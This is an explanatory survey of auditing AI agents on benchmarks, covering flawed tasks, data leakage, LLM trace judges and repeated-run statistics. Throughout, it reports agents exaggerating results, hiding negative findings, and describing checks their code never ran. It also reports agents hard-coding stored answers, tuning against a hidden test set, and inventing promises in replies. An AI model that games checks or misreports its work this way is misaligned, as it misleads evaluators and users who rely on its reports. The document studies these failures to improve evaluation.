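Kirgis and colleagues tested their approach on the 50 airline tasks in TAU-bench and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of them. Removing those tasks raised the average probability that an agent would solve a task five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures are equivalent to 10.4 of 50 tasks and 10 of 25, so the flawed tasks had contributed almost no successes. This is partly because the researchers started their search with tasks that nearly every agent had failed, so removing the flawed ones was bound to raise the average. The flaws do look real, since a team at Amazon had separately flagged 20 of the same 25 tasks.

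### An audit of 100 research tasks

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) is a larger audit that covered both successes and failures. It uses 100 research tasks based on published papers in seven fields. Each task describes what was known and what was unresolved, but withholds the paper's findings. In 30 tasks the agent has a numerical target, such as the best published result, and the other 70 are open-ended. The agent has to plan a study, search the literature, run the analysis, write a report and review its own work.

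Eight agents attempted every task, producing 800 runs that averaged 92 steps. Another agent, based on Claude Opus 5, then audited each run using the report, code, data files and logs, and it could rerun calculations. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which an automated auditor found known faults far more reliably with logs and code than with the finished paper alone.

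The auditor sorted the faults into 45 kinds. These are five of them:

| Fault | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent found a serious flaw in its own work and did not correct it | 82.5% |
| It exaggerated its findings or hid negative results | 78.1% |
| Its code did not carry out the method it described | 72.1% |
| It relied on a circular test or a shortcut | 69.0% |
| It was right for the wrong reason | 43.8% |

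These rates are hard to interpret because the auditor was instructed to cover 25 to 40 distinct problems in each run, and an auditor with a quota will report minor problems that another would ignore. On average, it recorded about 16 of the 45 kinds of fault per run. The rates also give a slight exaggeration the same weight as a fatal error. The auditor's labels agreed well overall with those of human experts on 50 runs, but Fei and colleagues don't report the agreement for each kind of fault.

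The 43.8% is also a share of all runs, including failed ones, so it does not mean that 43.8% of accepted answers were reached through shortcuts or invalid methods.

Fei and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the models, because the same faults appeared in all eight agents. But no model ran in more than one scaffold, and six of the eight agents ran in Claude Code. All eight also had the same kind of task and the same auditor. The shared faults could also come from the scaffold, the kind of task or the auditor.

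Individual cases give firmer evidence that graders accept bad work. In a chemistry task, Claude Opus 4.8 estimated how strongly a process favours one of two mirror-image forms of a molecule. It reported an energy difference of about 2.0 kilocalories per mole, compared with exactly zero in a control simulation. In its review, the agent noted that the control could only give zero because it had used identical sets of molecular positions for both forms, and that single estimates varied by about 9 kilocalories per mole. The agent left its conclusion unchanged, and the grader gave it full marks.

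Another run got full marks for a study of historical texts. Its report described a separate check of 44 items from the sources, but the code contained no such check.

### How simulated pulses matched a published result

In one case, an agent running MiniMax-M3 reproduced a paper's numbers by testing its method on data it had designed itself. The task was to sort noisy pulses into classes. The paper had improved its classifier in stages, one of which raised accuracy by 28.8 percentage points, and the final accuracy was about 90%.

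The agent simulated its pulses with a biexponential formula:

$V(t) = A\,(e^{-t/\tau_2} - e^{-t/\tau_1})$

Here $V$ is the signal strength at time $t$, and $A$ sets the pulse height. If $\tau_2$ is larger than $\tau_1$, the signal rises quickly, at a rate set mainly by $\tau_1$, and then fades at a rate set by $\tau_2$. The agent gave each class its own range for these parameters, generated pulses from them and added noise.

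Before the key stage, the classifier identified 40% of the pulses correctly. The agent then fitted the biexponential formula to each noisy pulse and gave the classifier the smooth fitted version instead. Accuracy rose to 68.8%, a gain of 28.8 points, as in the paper. The agent took the agreement as confirmation and concluded that the form of the input mattered most.

That result was almost inevitable because the agent had defined the simulated classes by the same parameters that the fit estimates, so recovering the parameters amounted to recovering the class label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pulses in one class have a $\tau_2$ between 10 and 12 microseconds and those in another between 20 and 22. If the fit to a noisy pulse gives 11.3, the pulse belongs to the first class.

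Fitting a curve to noisy pulses can be a valid method, and it should help if real pulses have this shape and pulses from different classes fade at different rates. Those two conditions can only be tested on real pulses. The agent assumed both when it wrote the simulation, so the gain in accuracy is not evidence for either.

The circular design explains why accuracy rose, but not why it rose by exactly 28.8 points. The agent controlled the noise and the parameter ranges, so it could have adjusted them until its numbers matched the paper's. Fei and colleagues don't say whether it did. They attribute the result to a hidden leak. The task's grader gave the run 0.63 out of 1.

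An auditor could test the agent's conclusion by running the same program on real pulses, or on simulated ones with a different shape. If the gain disappeared, that would mean it depended on the agent's choice of formula.

### Data leakage

The pulse case is an unusual form of data leakage, in which a model gets information that it would not have in real use. Leakage more often occurs when the examples used to test a model also influence how the analyst builds it.

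Suppose a study measures 10,000 genes in ten people, five ill and five healthy. Each gene is on or off at random in each person, so none of the genes is related to the illness. The probability that a given gene is on in all five ill people and off in all five healthy ones is $1/2^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. About ten of the 10,000 genes will therefore match the illness perfectly by luck.

An agent that makes the mistake of picking one of these ten genes before setting aside two people as a test will score 100%. If an agent with the same data and the same kind of model sets the two people aside first, it can use only the other eight to choose a gene. About 39 genes will match those eight perfectly ($10{,}000 / 2^8$), but only about ten of them will also match both test people. On average, the chosen gene will be right about each test person half the time, so this agent will report about 50% accuracy,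 which is the correct result for random data.

*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to measure the effect of five forms of leakage. It pairs each run that has a leak with one that doesn't, and both use the same data, test examples, type of model and measure of success. Any difference in score can then be attributed to the leak.

Human researchers make these mistakes too. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) recounts an earlier survey that found documented leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. The survey also noted that published code rarely includes the standard remedy of repeating the data preparation separately for each training set. Agents that learned to program partly from published code may have learned to omit this step.

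Whether a leak raises an agent's benchmark score depends on who holds the test data. If the benchmark tests the chosen gene on new people, the agent that leaked will score about 50%, like the other agent. A hidden test will not expose a leak that is also in the test data. For example, a model meant to predict at admission which hospital patients will die might use a column that staff fill in days later. If the hidden test data has the same column, the model will do well on the test but fail in the hospital, where the column is still empty when the doctor needs the prediction.

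*LeakBench* (2026), an audit for agents that build clinical models, looks for such columns by checking where each one came from. In a test on synthetic data, disguising the columns' names defeated a filter that searched for suspicious names, but not the origin check. However, the check relies on what the agent declares about a column's origin, and it does not cover leaks from the agent's own data preparation, such as choosing genes before setting aside the test group.

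Another approach, used in *AdaPRA* (2026), is to have an auditing agent write and run small tests. One test looks for a single column that predicts the answer almost perfectly. It would flag genes that predict well only by luck, but also a gene that really does cause a disease on its own, so someone still has to find out why the column predicts so well.

"Leakage" has other meanings in studies of agents. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) distinguishes leakage between training and test data from two problems described earlier: access to a task's solutions during the run, and recall of the task from the model's original training.

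### Cheating, invalid methods and unexpected methods

Audits often put very different faults in one category. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined 540 judgments that an automated judge made about papers written by AI agents. Of these, 450 (83%) were integrity failures, but the judge rarely found overt misconduct. It found pre-set values in place of real results in only 1% of the relevant checks. Mismatches between a paper and the work behind it were far more common. The code differed from the paper's description in 52% of checks, and numbers could not be traced to their source in 38%.

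An auditor who questions an accepted answer can reach one of three verdicts, each with different consequences. The agent cheated if it got the answer in a way the task ruled out. It used an invalid method if it did the analysis but the method can't support the answer. It used a valid but unexpected method if its analysis differs from the expert's but is still sound.

In the invented gene example, an agent that copies the reference answer of 412 from a leftover results file has cheated, and its score should not count. If a second agent reaches 405 because two errors cancel out, its method is invalid even though it did not cheat. The benchmark's builders should change the task so that this analysis fails, for instance by asking for the list of genes. If a third agent gets 405 using a different, well-tested statistical package, its answer should stand, and the builders should add its method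 to their list of accepted solutions.

A run can be invalid even when the agent discloses its shortcut. In one of Fei and colleagues' cases, the agent had to search for the best way to correct errors in a quantum computer. It submitted a program that returned a stored answer with the real search switched off, and said so in the program's documentation. The agent may have found that answer through a proper search in an earlier session, but the auditor ruled the run invalid because the submitted program did not do what the task required.

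A task's designers can be partly to blame for a shortcut. Another task asked agents to learn from training data how to solve certain equations, but its instructions gave the exact solution to one of them. An agent submitted that solution without reading the data. The answer is mathematically correct, and using information from the instructions would be sensible in most jobs. But it gives no evidence of whether the agent could have learned the solution from data, which the task was meant to test.

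Auditors may apply their own categories inconsistently. One agent had to choose settings for a program that detects attacks on computer networks. It made 128 submissions to the benchmark's scoring service and kept the settings that did best on the hidden test. Fei and colleagues use this run as their example of data leakage, yet the validity check passed it. The benchmark provided the scoring service, so the agent may not have broken a rule. The reported score is still too high, because the agent chose its settings using the same test that produced the score.

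Kapoor and colleagues' list of shortcuts includes a run that could belong in the third category. GPT-5 could not get a paper's code to work, so it calculated the results directly from the data by a different method. This breaks the benchmark's instructions, but it may be sound science, and a matching result from a second method would support the paper better than a rerun of the same code.

Unexpected methods are especially likely when the target is a published result. NatureBench, which Fei and colleagues classify as grading only the endpoint, tests whether coding agents can match the best results in papers from the Nature journals. An agent could do so by rediscovering the paper's scientific idea or by training a general-purpose neural network well. Fei and colleagues' audit includes a run of the second kind, in which the agent had to work out physical parameters from the behaviour of six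 systems. The agent trained mostly standard networks and beat the reference result on four of the six, and the auditor judged its work valid. Such a result is good evidence of engineering skill, but it does not show that the agent could have come up with a paper's idea.

The most recent agents show at least one of these faults much less often. In *Beyond fabrication*, the code failed to match the paper in 56% to 84% of checks for six of the nine agents. The rate was 28% for Claude Opus 5.5, 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

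### Whether better benchmarks would make audits unnecessary

Some people object that audits don't fix the underlying problem, which is that benchmarks accept answers from unsound analyses. They argue that if a benchmark rejected those answers, nobody would need to read the traces of successful runs.

*HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), a particle physics benchmark, comes close to this ideal. Agents submit a complete analysis program, which the benchmark runs on several hidden data sets. An agent that hard-coded an answer or got lucky on one data set would probably fail on the others. The benchmark's developers also wrote nine flawed submissions, such as one that overstated every uncertainty, and ten that tried to cheat, for example by reading the true answers. They designed the scoring so that neither flaws nor cheating could raise a submission's score above that of the expert's analysis.

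Many existing benchmarks have simpler faults that their builders could remove without reading traces. *DSGym*, a framework for testing data-science agents, found that a substantial portion of the tasks in current benchmarks can be solved without the data. Builders can find these tasks by running each one with its data files removed.

Kirgis and colleagues accept that a perfect benchmark would not need audits, but doubt that anyone can build one for long, open-ended tasks, because agents find routes that the designers did not foresee. The tests in *HEP-Ex-Bench* are good evidence that the score resists those 19 submissions, but the builders thought of all 19 themselves, so the tests don't show whether it resists routes they did not foresee.

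The revision of one coding benchmark also suggests that good benchmarks depend on audits. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), an AI agent first compared the instructions, tests and reference solution of each of the 731 original tasks without running anything, and a person reviewed its findings. This flagged 161 tasks. The team then ran four agents on every task and examined the failures, which flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first check had not. By the end, the team had repaired or removed 480 tasks, or 66%. In 22 of these, the main defect was that the instructions gave away part of the solution or the tests.

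The objection holds for known shortcuts. Once an audit has found one, a test can block it in every later run with little effort, whereas reading traces is slow and auditors make mistakes. Benchmark builders should therefore turn audit findings into tests wherever they can. This is harder for open-ended research, such as 70 of the 100 tasks in the August audit. Those tasks have no numerical target, and an auditor has to read the code to find out whether an experiment could have produced a different result.

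## Using language models to judge traces

Auditors usually have an LLM judge read the traces, because people can't read enough of them. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, note that some evaluations use 100 million to 1 billion tokens on a single task. Much of that is text the agent rereads at each step, but the rest is still too much for a person to read for every run.

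Judging a trace is harder than judging a final answer, because the language model has to assess whether the analysis was sound instead of only comparing two answers. Its verdicts need testing like any other measurement.

### What a trace judge receives and returns

The judge's prompt normally contains the task, the trace and a rubric, which is a list of criteria for scoring the run. The software company LatchBio wrote rubrics for its benchmarks of biological data analysis. In one task, the agent must find which patterns of gene activity mark the parts of a lung tumour most closely related to distant metastases. The cells carry inherited DNA edits that record their ancestry. The rubric covers steps that any good solution should include, such as matching metastases to parts of the tumour by these edits rather than by similar gene activity.

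In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*, Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) left these steps to a judge. They considered grading intermediate results with a fixed program instead, but asking the agent for those results could have revealed the intended solution.

Some judges give one verdict on the whole run. Mohl and colleagues use a scale from 0 (no evidence of a flaw) to 3 (a clear flaw that affects whether runs pass). Others assess each step. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, the judge identifies each step's subgoal and assesses whether it was feasible at that point and whether the agent made progress. Step verdicts help a human reader decide where to look, but a run can have hundreds of steps, and the judge can be wrong about any of them.

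### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are bad, and a judge catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones.

| | Judge flags the run | Judge passes the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Good runs | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of bad runs that the judge flags, here 45/50 = 90%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are bad, here 45/140 = 32%. About two-thirds of the flags are wrong because good runs outnumber bad ones 19 to 1. If half the runs were bad, the same judge would have a precision of 90%.

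The judge is right about 900 of the 1,000 runs, but a program that passed every run would be right about 950. Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$\kappa = \dfrac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$

The judge flags 14% of runs and 5% are bad, so chance agreement is 0.14 × 0.05 + 0.86 × 0.95 = 0.824. With observed agreement of 0.9, kappa is (0.9 − 0.824) / 0.176 ≈ 0.43. If half the runs were bad, kappa would be 0.8. A kappa measured on a test set with many bad runs is therefore a poor guide to how the judge will perform where bad runs are rare.

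When faults are rare, the judge's errors also distort estimates of how common they are. Here the judge flags 14% of runs, almost three times the true rate. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them, as in the DRX1 carrier problem: (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 5%. But if the judge actually flagged 12% of good runs and the evaluator still assumed 10%, the estimate would be 5% when the true rate was only 2.6%.

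### Agreement with experts

Published comparisons often find that language-model judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *ClawTrack* (2026), three experts scored 50 agent turns on four aspects. Kappa was 0.851 between the judge and the experts and 0.874 among the experts. Of the aspects described, agreement was lowest on whether the agent had properly verified its results, because the experts and the judge could differ on how much verification is enough, which is a central question in data analysis.

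Agreement is usually higher for average scores than for single traces. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests how agents plan experiments, reports a rank correlation between experts of 0.940 for models' average scores but 0.651 for individual traces. The correlations between experts and the judge on individual traces were 0.590 and 0.723 for the two skills tested. Random errors cancel in an average, so a judge can rank models well and still be unreliable about whether a particular run was sound. Averaging would not remove a consistent preference for one model's style.

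### Faults planted in correct runs

People can miss faults too, so another way to test a judge is to use runs in which the researcher planted the faults. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) does this with a simulated customer-support desk. A scripted agent always follows the correct procedure: identify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, check eligibility, pay the refund or pass the case on, and reply. A program then changes one step and reruns the edited calls, so the simulated desk, not the program's author, produces the results in the trace. The test set has 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six kinds of fault.

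Four kinds leave the final reply unchanged. For example, the agent pays the right refund without checking eligibility. The equivalent in data analysis is skipping a quality check when all the samples happen to be clean.

Mohammadi used Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, as both an outcome judge and a step judge. The outcome judge received only the customer's request and the final reply, while the step judge received the whole trace and instructions to check each step. Mohammadi also used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, as a step judge. The last column applies the measured rates to a set where only 5% of runs are faulty.

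| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | Precision if 5% of runs are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, request and reply only | 61% | 33% | 9% |
| Qwen 14B, every step | 86% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 8B, every step | 99% | 100% | 5% |

The Llama judge has the highest recall only because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. The Qwen step judge's 100% precision is uncertain. It raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%, which would lower its precision to 55%.

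On the four kinds of fault that don't affect the reply, the outcome judge flagged 34% to 76% of faulty runs. It could not have detected these faults, because its input was the same as for the correct runs. It flagged some kinds of request more often than others, whether or not the agent had made a mistake. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the share of correct originals that a judge flags from the share of their faulty copies that it flags. On these faults, the difference was 0 for the outcome judge and 1, the maximum, for the Qwen step judge.

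The difference depended on the judge's instructions as well as on what the judge was shown. When the Qwen judge saw every step but was told to report only faults that affected the reply, the difference fell from 1 to 0.69.

The step judge saw the whole trace but didn't check the agent's reply against it. In some replies, the agent followed the procedure but added an invented promise, such as saying that it had cancelled a subscription. The judge caught 9 of these 50 faults, and 8 of those 9 had the same wording. Taking a majority vote of three verdicts tripled the cost without helping, mainly because all three usually missed the same promises. A data-analysis report that describes a check the agent never ran has the same kind of fault, so a judge may need a separate instruction to compare each claim in the report with the trace.

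These rates come from one simple setting and two small models far behind the best current models. A stronger judge would probably catch more of the invented promises, but no judge given only the request and reply can detect a fault that leaves both unchanged.

### Scanning benchmark traces for flaws

Mohl and colleagues tested judges, which they call scanners, on ordinary traces from widely used benchmarks. The scanners look for four problems: the agent could get the answer without doing the task, a tool was broken, the answer was easy to guess, or the required format was unclear. Five reviewers developed the rubrics and then made 742 checks of traces from the test set. Because the reviewers deliberately checked many flagged traces, the researchers reweighted the results to represent the whole set.

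| Problem | Scanner model | Recall | Good traces wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | GPT-5.4 | 70% | 16% | 39% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 5% | 62% |
| Easy to guess | GPT-5.4 | 93% | 14% | 62% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 6% | 69% |
| Unclear format | GPT-5.4 | 25% | 3% | 37% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 11% | 31% |
| Broken tool | GPT-5.4 | 74% | 11% | 16% |
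| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 8% | 12% |

GPT-5.4's results for broken tools show the effect of rare faults in practice. Its recall and false-alarm rate are not much worse than those of the judge in the invented example, but five out of six of its flags were wrong. These three figures imply that only about 3% of traces had the problem.

Some false alarms happened because the scanner lacked information about how a benchmark was meant to work. CORE-Bench leaves software packages uninstalled by design, since setting them up is part of the task, and GPT-5.4 often reported this as a broken tool. The scanners also found real flaws. The instructions for one CORE-Bench task were to run three scripts and read the labels from the resulting plot. The agent found the labels in the plotting script and never ran the three scripts, and a reviewer confirmed that this made the result invalid.

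The human check has two weaknesses. The reviewers could see the scanners' output before they decided, which probably made them agree with it more often. The recall figures also rest on few confirmed cases. There were only 10 for broken tools, so the 95% interval around GPT-5.4's 74% recall runs from 42% to 100%. Mohl and colleagues estimate that a useful recall figure needs about 100 confirmed cases. If 10% of traces have a flaw, reviewers would have to read about 1,000 traces to find that many.

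It takes fewer traces to show that a flaw is uncommon. Suppose a scanner catches half of the flawed traces, and a search of 120 traces finds no confirmed flaw. If 5% of traces were flawed, the scanner would catch a flaw in 2.5% of traces on average, so the chance of finding none in 120 would be only $0.975^{120}$ ≈ 5%.

### High rubric scores with wrong answers

LatchBio compared judges' scores with final answers on *scBench-Long*, a benchmark of 21 tasks that use measurements from individual cells. A fixed program grades the final answer, which the agent must give in a set vocabulary. *scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 125 of 1,068 runs passed, and that the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, passed 25%.

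Four language models also scored the traces against rubrics. They agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.90 between pairs of judges. Runs that passed scored 75.9% on average, compared with 58.7% for runs that failed. A high score is informative, but it doesn't reliably identify a correct run. Of the 106 runs with the highest scores, only 47 (44%) had the right answer, compared with 12% of all runs.

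A failed run may still deserve a high score from the judge. In one task, the agent had to compare tumour cells attached to immune cells with tumour cells on their own. Agents often found plausible differences but then claimed to know what caused them. Because the researchers had collected the cells after attachment, the data couldn't show whether a difference arose before or after contact. No run passed, but an agent that found plausible differences may deserve many of the rubric's points even though its conclusion is wrong. In other cases, the judge may have been too generous, or the grader may have rejected a valid conclusion that the benchmark's designers didn't expect. Experts would have to read the traces to find out which.

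LatchBio's spatial benchmark gives stronger evidence of a problem with the scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 were among the models that tied for the most correct answers, but Gemini's average rubric score was 46.5% and GPT-5.5's was about 63%. After the researchers adjusted for the task and the result, models' average scores still ranged from 27 points below expectation to 12 points above. All four judges were OpenAI or Anthropic models, and traces from those two companies' models scored highest. The judges may have preferred a familiar style, but those agents may also have done more of the intermediate work correctly.

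LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology* keeps the fixed grading of final answers as its main result and uses rubric scores to diagnose failures. The fixed grade is reproducible, whereas rubric scores depend on the prompt and the judge. This is a good reason to rank agents by their answers, but an answer from an unsound analysis can still pass. An auditor looking for such answers could start with runs that passed despite a low rubric score.

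*BiomniBench*, by contrast, scores the whole trace as its main result, to avoid accepting lucky answers and rejecting valid alternatives. An original author of the underlying paper or another expert helped develop each of its 100 biomedical data-analysis tasks, which should make the rubrics better. But the leading and open-weight models scored within a few points of each other, and a judge's preference for one style, if as large as LatchBio's results suggest, could easily change their order.

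### Judging without an expert's sequence

Writing a rubric usually requires an expert who knows the task. *Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method that needs neither a task-specific rubric nor a reference sequence. TRACE records every tool call, with its inputs and result, in an "evidence bank". An LLM judge uses this record to decide whether each of the agent's thoughts follows from the evidence so far, and whether the agent tried a sensible alternative after a tool failed. For runs with a correct answer, the judge also picks out the smallest set of results needed to reach that answer. The efficiency score is the size of this set divided by the total number of results.

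Kim and colleagues tested the method by adding unnecessary steps, unsupported thoughts and tool failures to correct traces. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, organising the evidence this way raised accuracy at finding unnecessary steps from 81% to 94%, but accuracy at finding unsupported thoughts rose only from 94% to 95%. On a second data set, which tested only efficiency, the method made little difference for the larger models.

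The efficiency score shares a weakness with success weighted by path length, since it can penalise a sensible extra check but not a missing one. In the invented gene example, the judge might keep four of the eight results, for a score of 4/8. If the agent also ran the missing quality check and found every sample clean, the score could fall to 4/9.

### Checking evidence without a judge

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) scores traces with a fixed program instead of an LLM judge. For each question, a "contract" specifies which records the agent must look at and which it may not use. The program compares this contract with the agent's recorded searches and retrievals, so the same trace always gets the same score. Flynt tested the system on simulated company records.

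In one case, an agent said that nobody had created a certain page, although the page existed and the agent had never opened it. Two language models acting as judges scored the response 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1, while GroundEval scored it 0. The judges had seen only the question and the response, while GroundEval had the correct answer and the trace. The case confirms that judges can mistake a fluent response for a correct one. It doesn't show that a fixed program is better than a judge that reads the trace, and an ordinary answer key would also have caught this mistake.

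Fixed rules work best for steps that every sound analysis has to include, such as the quality check in the gene task. Even there, a program could confirm that the agent opened the quality report but not that the agent understood it. Rules can also be too strict. Mohammadi wrote a rule that required the support agent to use its tools in a set order. It caught all 50 planted cases of a wrong tool, but on runs by a real agent, it also flagged 27 of the 47 that had passed the other rules.

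### Who judges the judge?

One objection to LLM judges is that if evaluators can't trust an agent's answer without examining how the agent worked, they have no more reason to trust a judge's verdict. A second model could check the judge, but it would need checking too. Reading long traces repeatedly is also expensive, and the money might be better spent on more runs or more tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues reply that an imperfect signal can still be worth its cost. They argue that looking for one behaviour in a trace is much easier than carrying out a long task, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can be a competent judge. The judge also reads the trace only a few times, whereas an agent processes its growing history at every step.

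Mohammadi's study only partly supports their claim about competence. Qwen 14B caught every planted fault that left the reply unchanged, but it did worse when judging its own runs as an agent. The rule checker or the final outcome showed a fault in 13 of 60 such runs, and Qwen flagged only 6 of those 13 as a step judge. In the other seven, the agent had stopped after looking up the order and replied as if the case were settled. The planted faults included no early stops of that kind.

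The stronger argument for using a judge is that it reduces how much people have to read. In the example with 50 bad runs out of 1,000, a person who reads the 140 flagged runs will find 45 of the bad ones, assuming the person recognises them. Reading 140 runs at random would turn up about 7. A judge with 32% precision is therefore very useful for choosing which runs to read, although its flags alone are a poor basis for calling a run unsound.

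Evaluators can also end the regress by testing the judge on runs whose faults they already know, either because people labeled the runs or because researchers planted the faults. Neither method gives a perfect standard, but both let evaluators estimate the judge's error rates without using another model.

### What a trace study should report

Readers need enough information to estimate how many of the judge's verdicts are wrong. For each kind of fault, a study should report recall, the false-alarm rate, the number of confirmed cases behind those rates, and an estimate of how common the fault is. It should also publish the prompt, the rubric and exactly what the judge saw, and name the model and the software that ran it. When Mohammadi reran the outcome judge with the same model and traces but newer software, its recall on faults that left the reply unchanged fell from 34–76% to 20–26%.

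Human reviewers should label the runs before they see the judge's verdicts. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts did this for 100 randomly chosen traces, using the same information as the judge. This makes the comparison fair, but people with the same information can make the same mistakes. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know how CORE-Bench works might also mistake the missing packages for a fault. Some traces should therefore go to reviewers who can consult the benchmark's code and documentation, as the reviewers in Mohl and colleagues' study could.

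To estimate how many bad runs the judge missed, the reviewers also need to read runs that it passed. A small sample is not enough when faults are rare. In the example, only 5 of the 860 unflagged runs are bad, so a random sample of 50 would contain none of them about three times out of four. Planting faults can supply more known cases with little extra work, but a study should report results for planted and natural faults separately, because the planted ones may be easier to catch.

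## Repeating runs and comparing many AI analysts

A single run can show that an agent is able to reach an answer, but evaluators have to run the same task several times to estimate how often it does. Repetition also helps when a question has no agreed answer, because it shows how much the conclusion depends on choices that a reader of one report might never notice.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

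pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, then pass@k is

$1 - (1-p)^k$

and pass^k is

$p^k$

For an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, five runs give a pass@5 of $1 - 0.3^5$ ≈ 99.8% and a pass^5 of $0.7^5$ ≈ 16.8%. The agent will almost certainly succeed at least once in five tries, and will probably also fail at least once.

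The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on whether anyone can recognise a correct answer. Researchers first used pass@k for code generation, where a programmer can test every attempt and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (2024), the customer-service benchmark discussed earlier, proposed pass^k for jobs where an agent has to be right every time. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, argue that pass@k is a poor fit for statistical analysis because reaching a conclusion once is not enough to establish it. A biologist with five different gene counts usually has no test to identify the right one.

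The biologist could use the majority answer. If each run is right 70% of the time, at least three of the five will be right about 84% of the time. But if each run is right only 30% of the time, that figure falls to 16%, so voting makes a weak agent less accurate.

In practice, evaluators don't know $p$ and have to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If $c$ of $n$ runs succeeded, the standard estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes:

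$\dbinom{c}{k} \Big/ \dbinom{n}{k}$

With 7 successes in 10 runs, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, so the standard estimate of pass^5 is 8.3%. Raising the observed 70% to the fifth power would give 16.8%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this shortcut gives too high a figure on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the fifth power by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. The standard estimate is right on average but very noisy. One more success would have moved it to 22.2%, so ten runs of one task are too few to measure pass^5 well.

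### What an average can hide

An average success rate of 50% can describe two very different agents:

| Agent | Average | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the tasks and never solves the others | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |

People can depend on the agent in the top row once they know which half of the tasks it can do, but they need to check every answer from the agent in the bottom row. They can't tell the two agents apart by running each task only once.

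Real agents fall somewhere in between. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks. One agent had an average success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If it had solved every task 34.4% of the time, its pass@5 would have been about 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%, so its chance of success must have varied widely between tasks. Because of this variation, evaluators need to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. Applying the formula to the overall average would have given 0.5% here instead of 15.5%.

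In another set of repeated runs, from *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks were solved at least once in five attempts, but only 12 were solved every time. *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents on biological image analysis, found that scores for three attempts at the same task differed by more than 0.2 in 40% of cases. For five of the six agents, the best attempts scored within 0.04 of one another, while the worst differed by 0.18. Comparing only best attempts would have missed most of the difference between these agents. Run length was again a poor guide to quality. When the three attempts disagreed, the longest was the best in only 20 of 70 cases.

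As with Terminal-Bench-Science, repeating each task makes the overall score more precise only up to a point. Suppose an evaluator runs each of $M$ tasks $N$ times. Let $v$ be the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and $q$ the average of $p(1-p)$, which measures the randomness within a task. The variance of the average score is

$\dfrac{v}{M} + \dfrac{q}{NM}$

More runs shrink only the second term. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 runs per task, the standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have given 2.5 points.

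With one run per task, chance can easily account for a small improvement. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across ten runs. They still varied at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model's choice of next word least random.

### The same mistake every time

Repeating runs can't expose an error that the agent makes every time, and runs can share an error because they use the same model and instructions. In the invented gene example, an agent that always divided each count by the sample's total might answer about 405 and pass every time. Its pass^5 would be 100%, although the method is unreliable on other data.

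*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a set of multi-stage analytical tasks, shows that an agent can be consistently wrong. Its tasks are labelled "go", "divert" or "stop". Claude Sonnet 5 failed all three attempts at each of the 18 "divert" tasks, as did GLM-5.3-Flash. On the "go" tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded at least once on 47.9% and every time on 29.2%. An evaluator who looked only at consistency would rate it as more dependable on the "divert" tasks, where it was always wrong. These errors were detectable because the benchmark's reference answers contained the right decisions. If the reference answers had contained the same mistakes, the agent's answers would all have been marked correct.

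In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) try to catch answers that are consistent but baseless by also giving the agent data with nothing to find. They ran GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 data sets, each with a yes-or-no question, and had it answer on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The agent analysed each real data set 100 times, as well as 100 copies of it in which the researchers had shuffled every column separately to destroy any relationship between the columns. They accepted a "yes" only if the average answer on the real data was reliably above 50 and the two sets of answers overlapped by less than 0.2, where 1 means identical.

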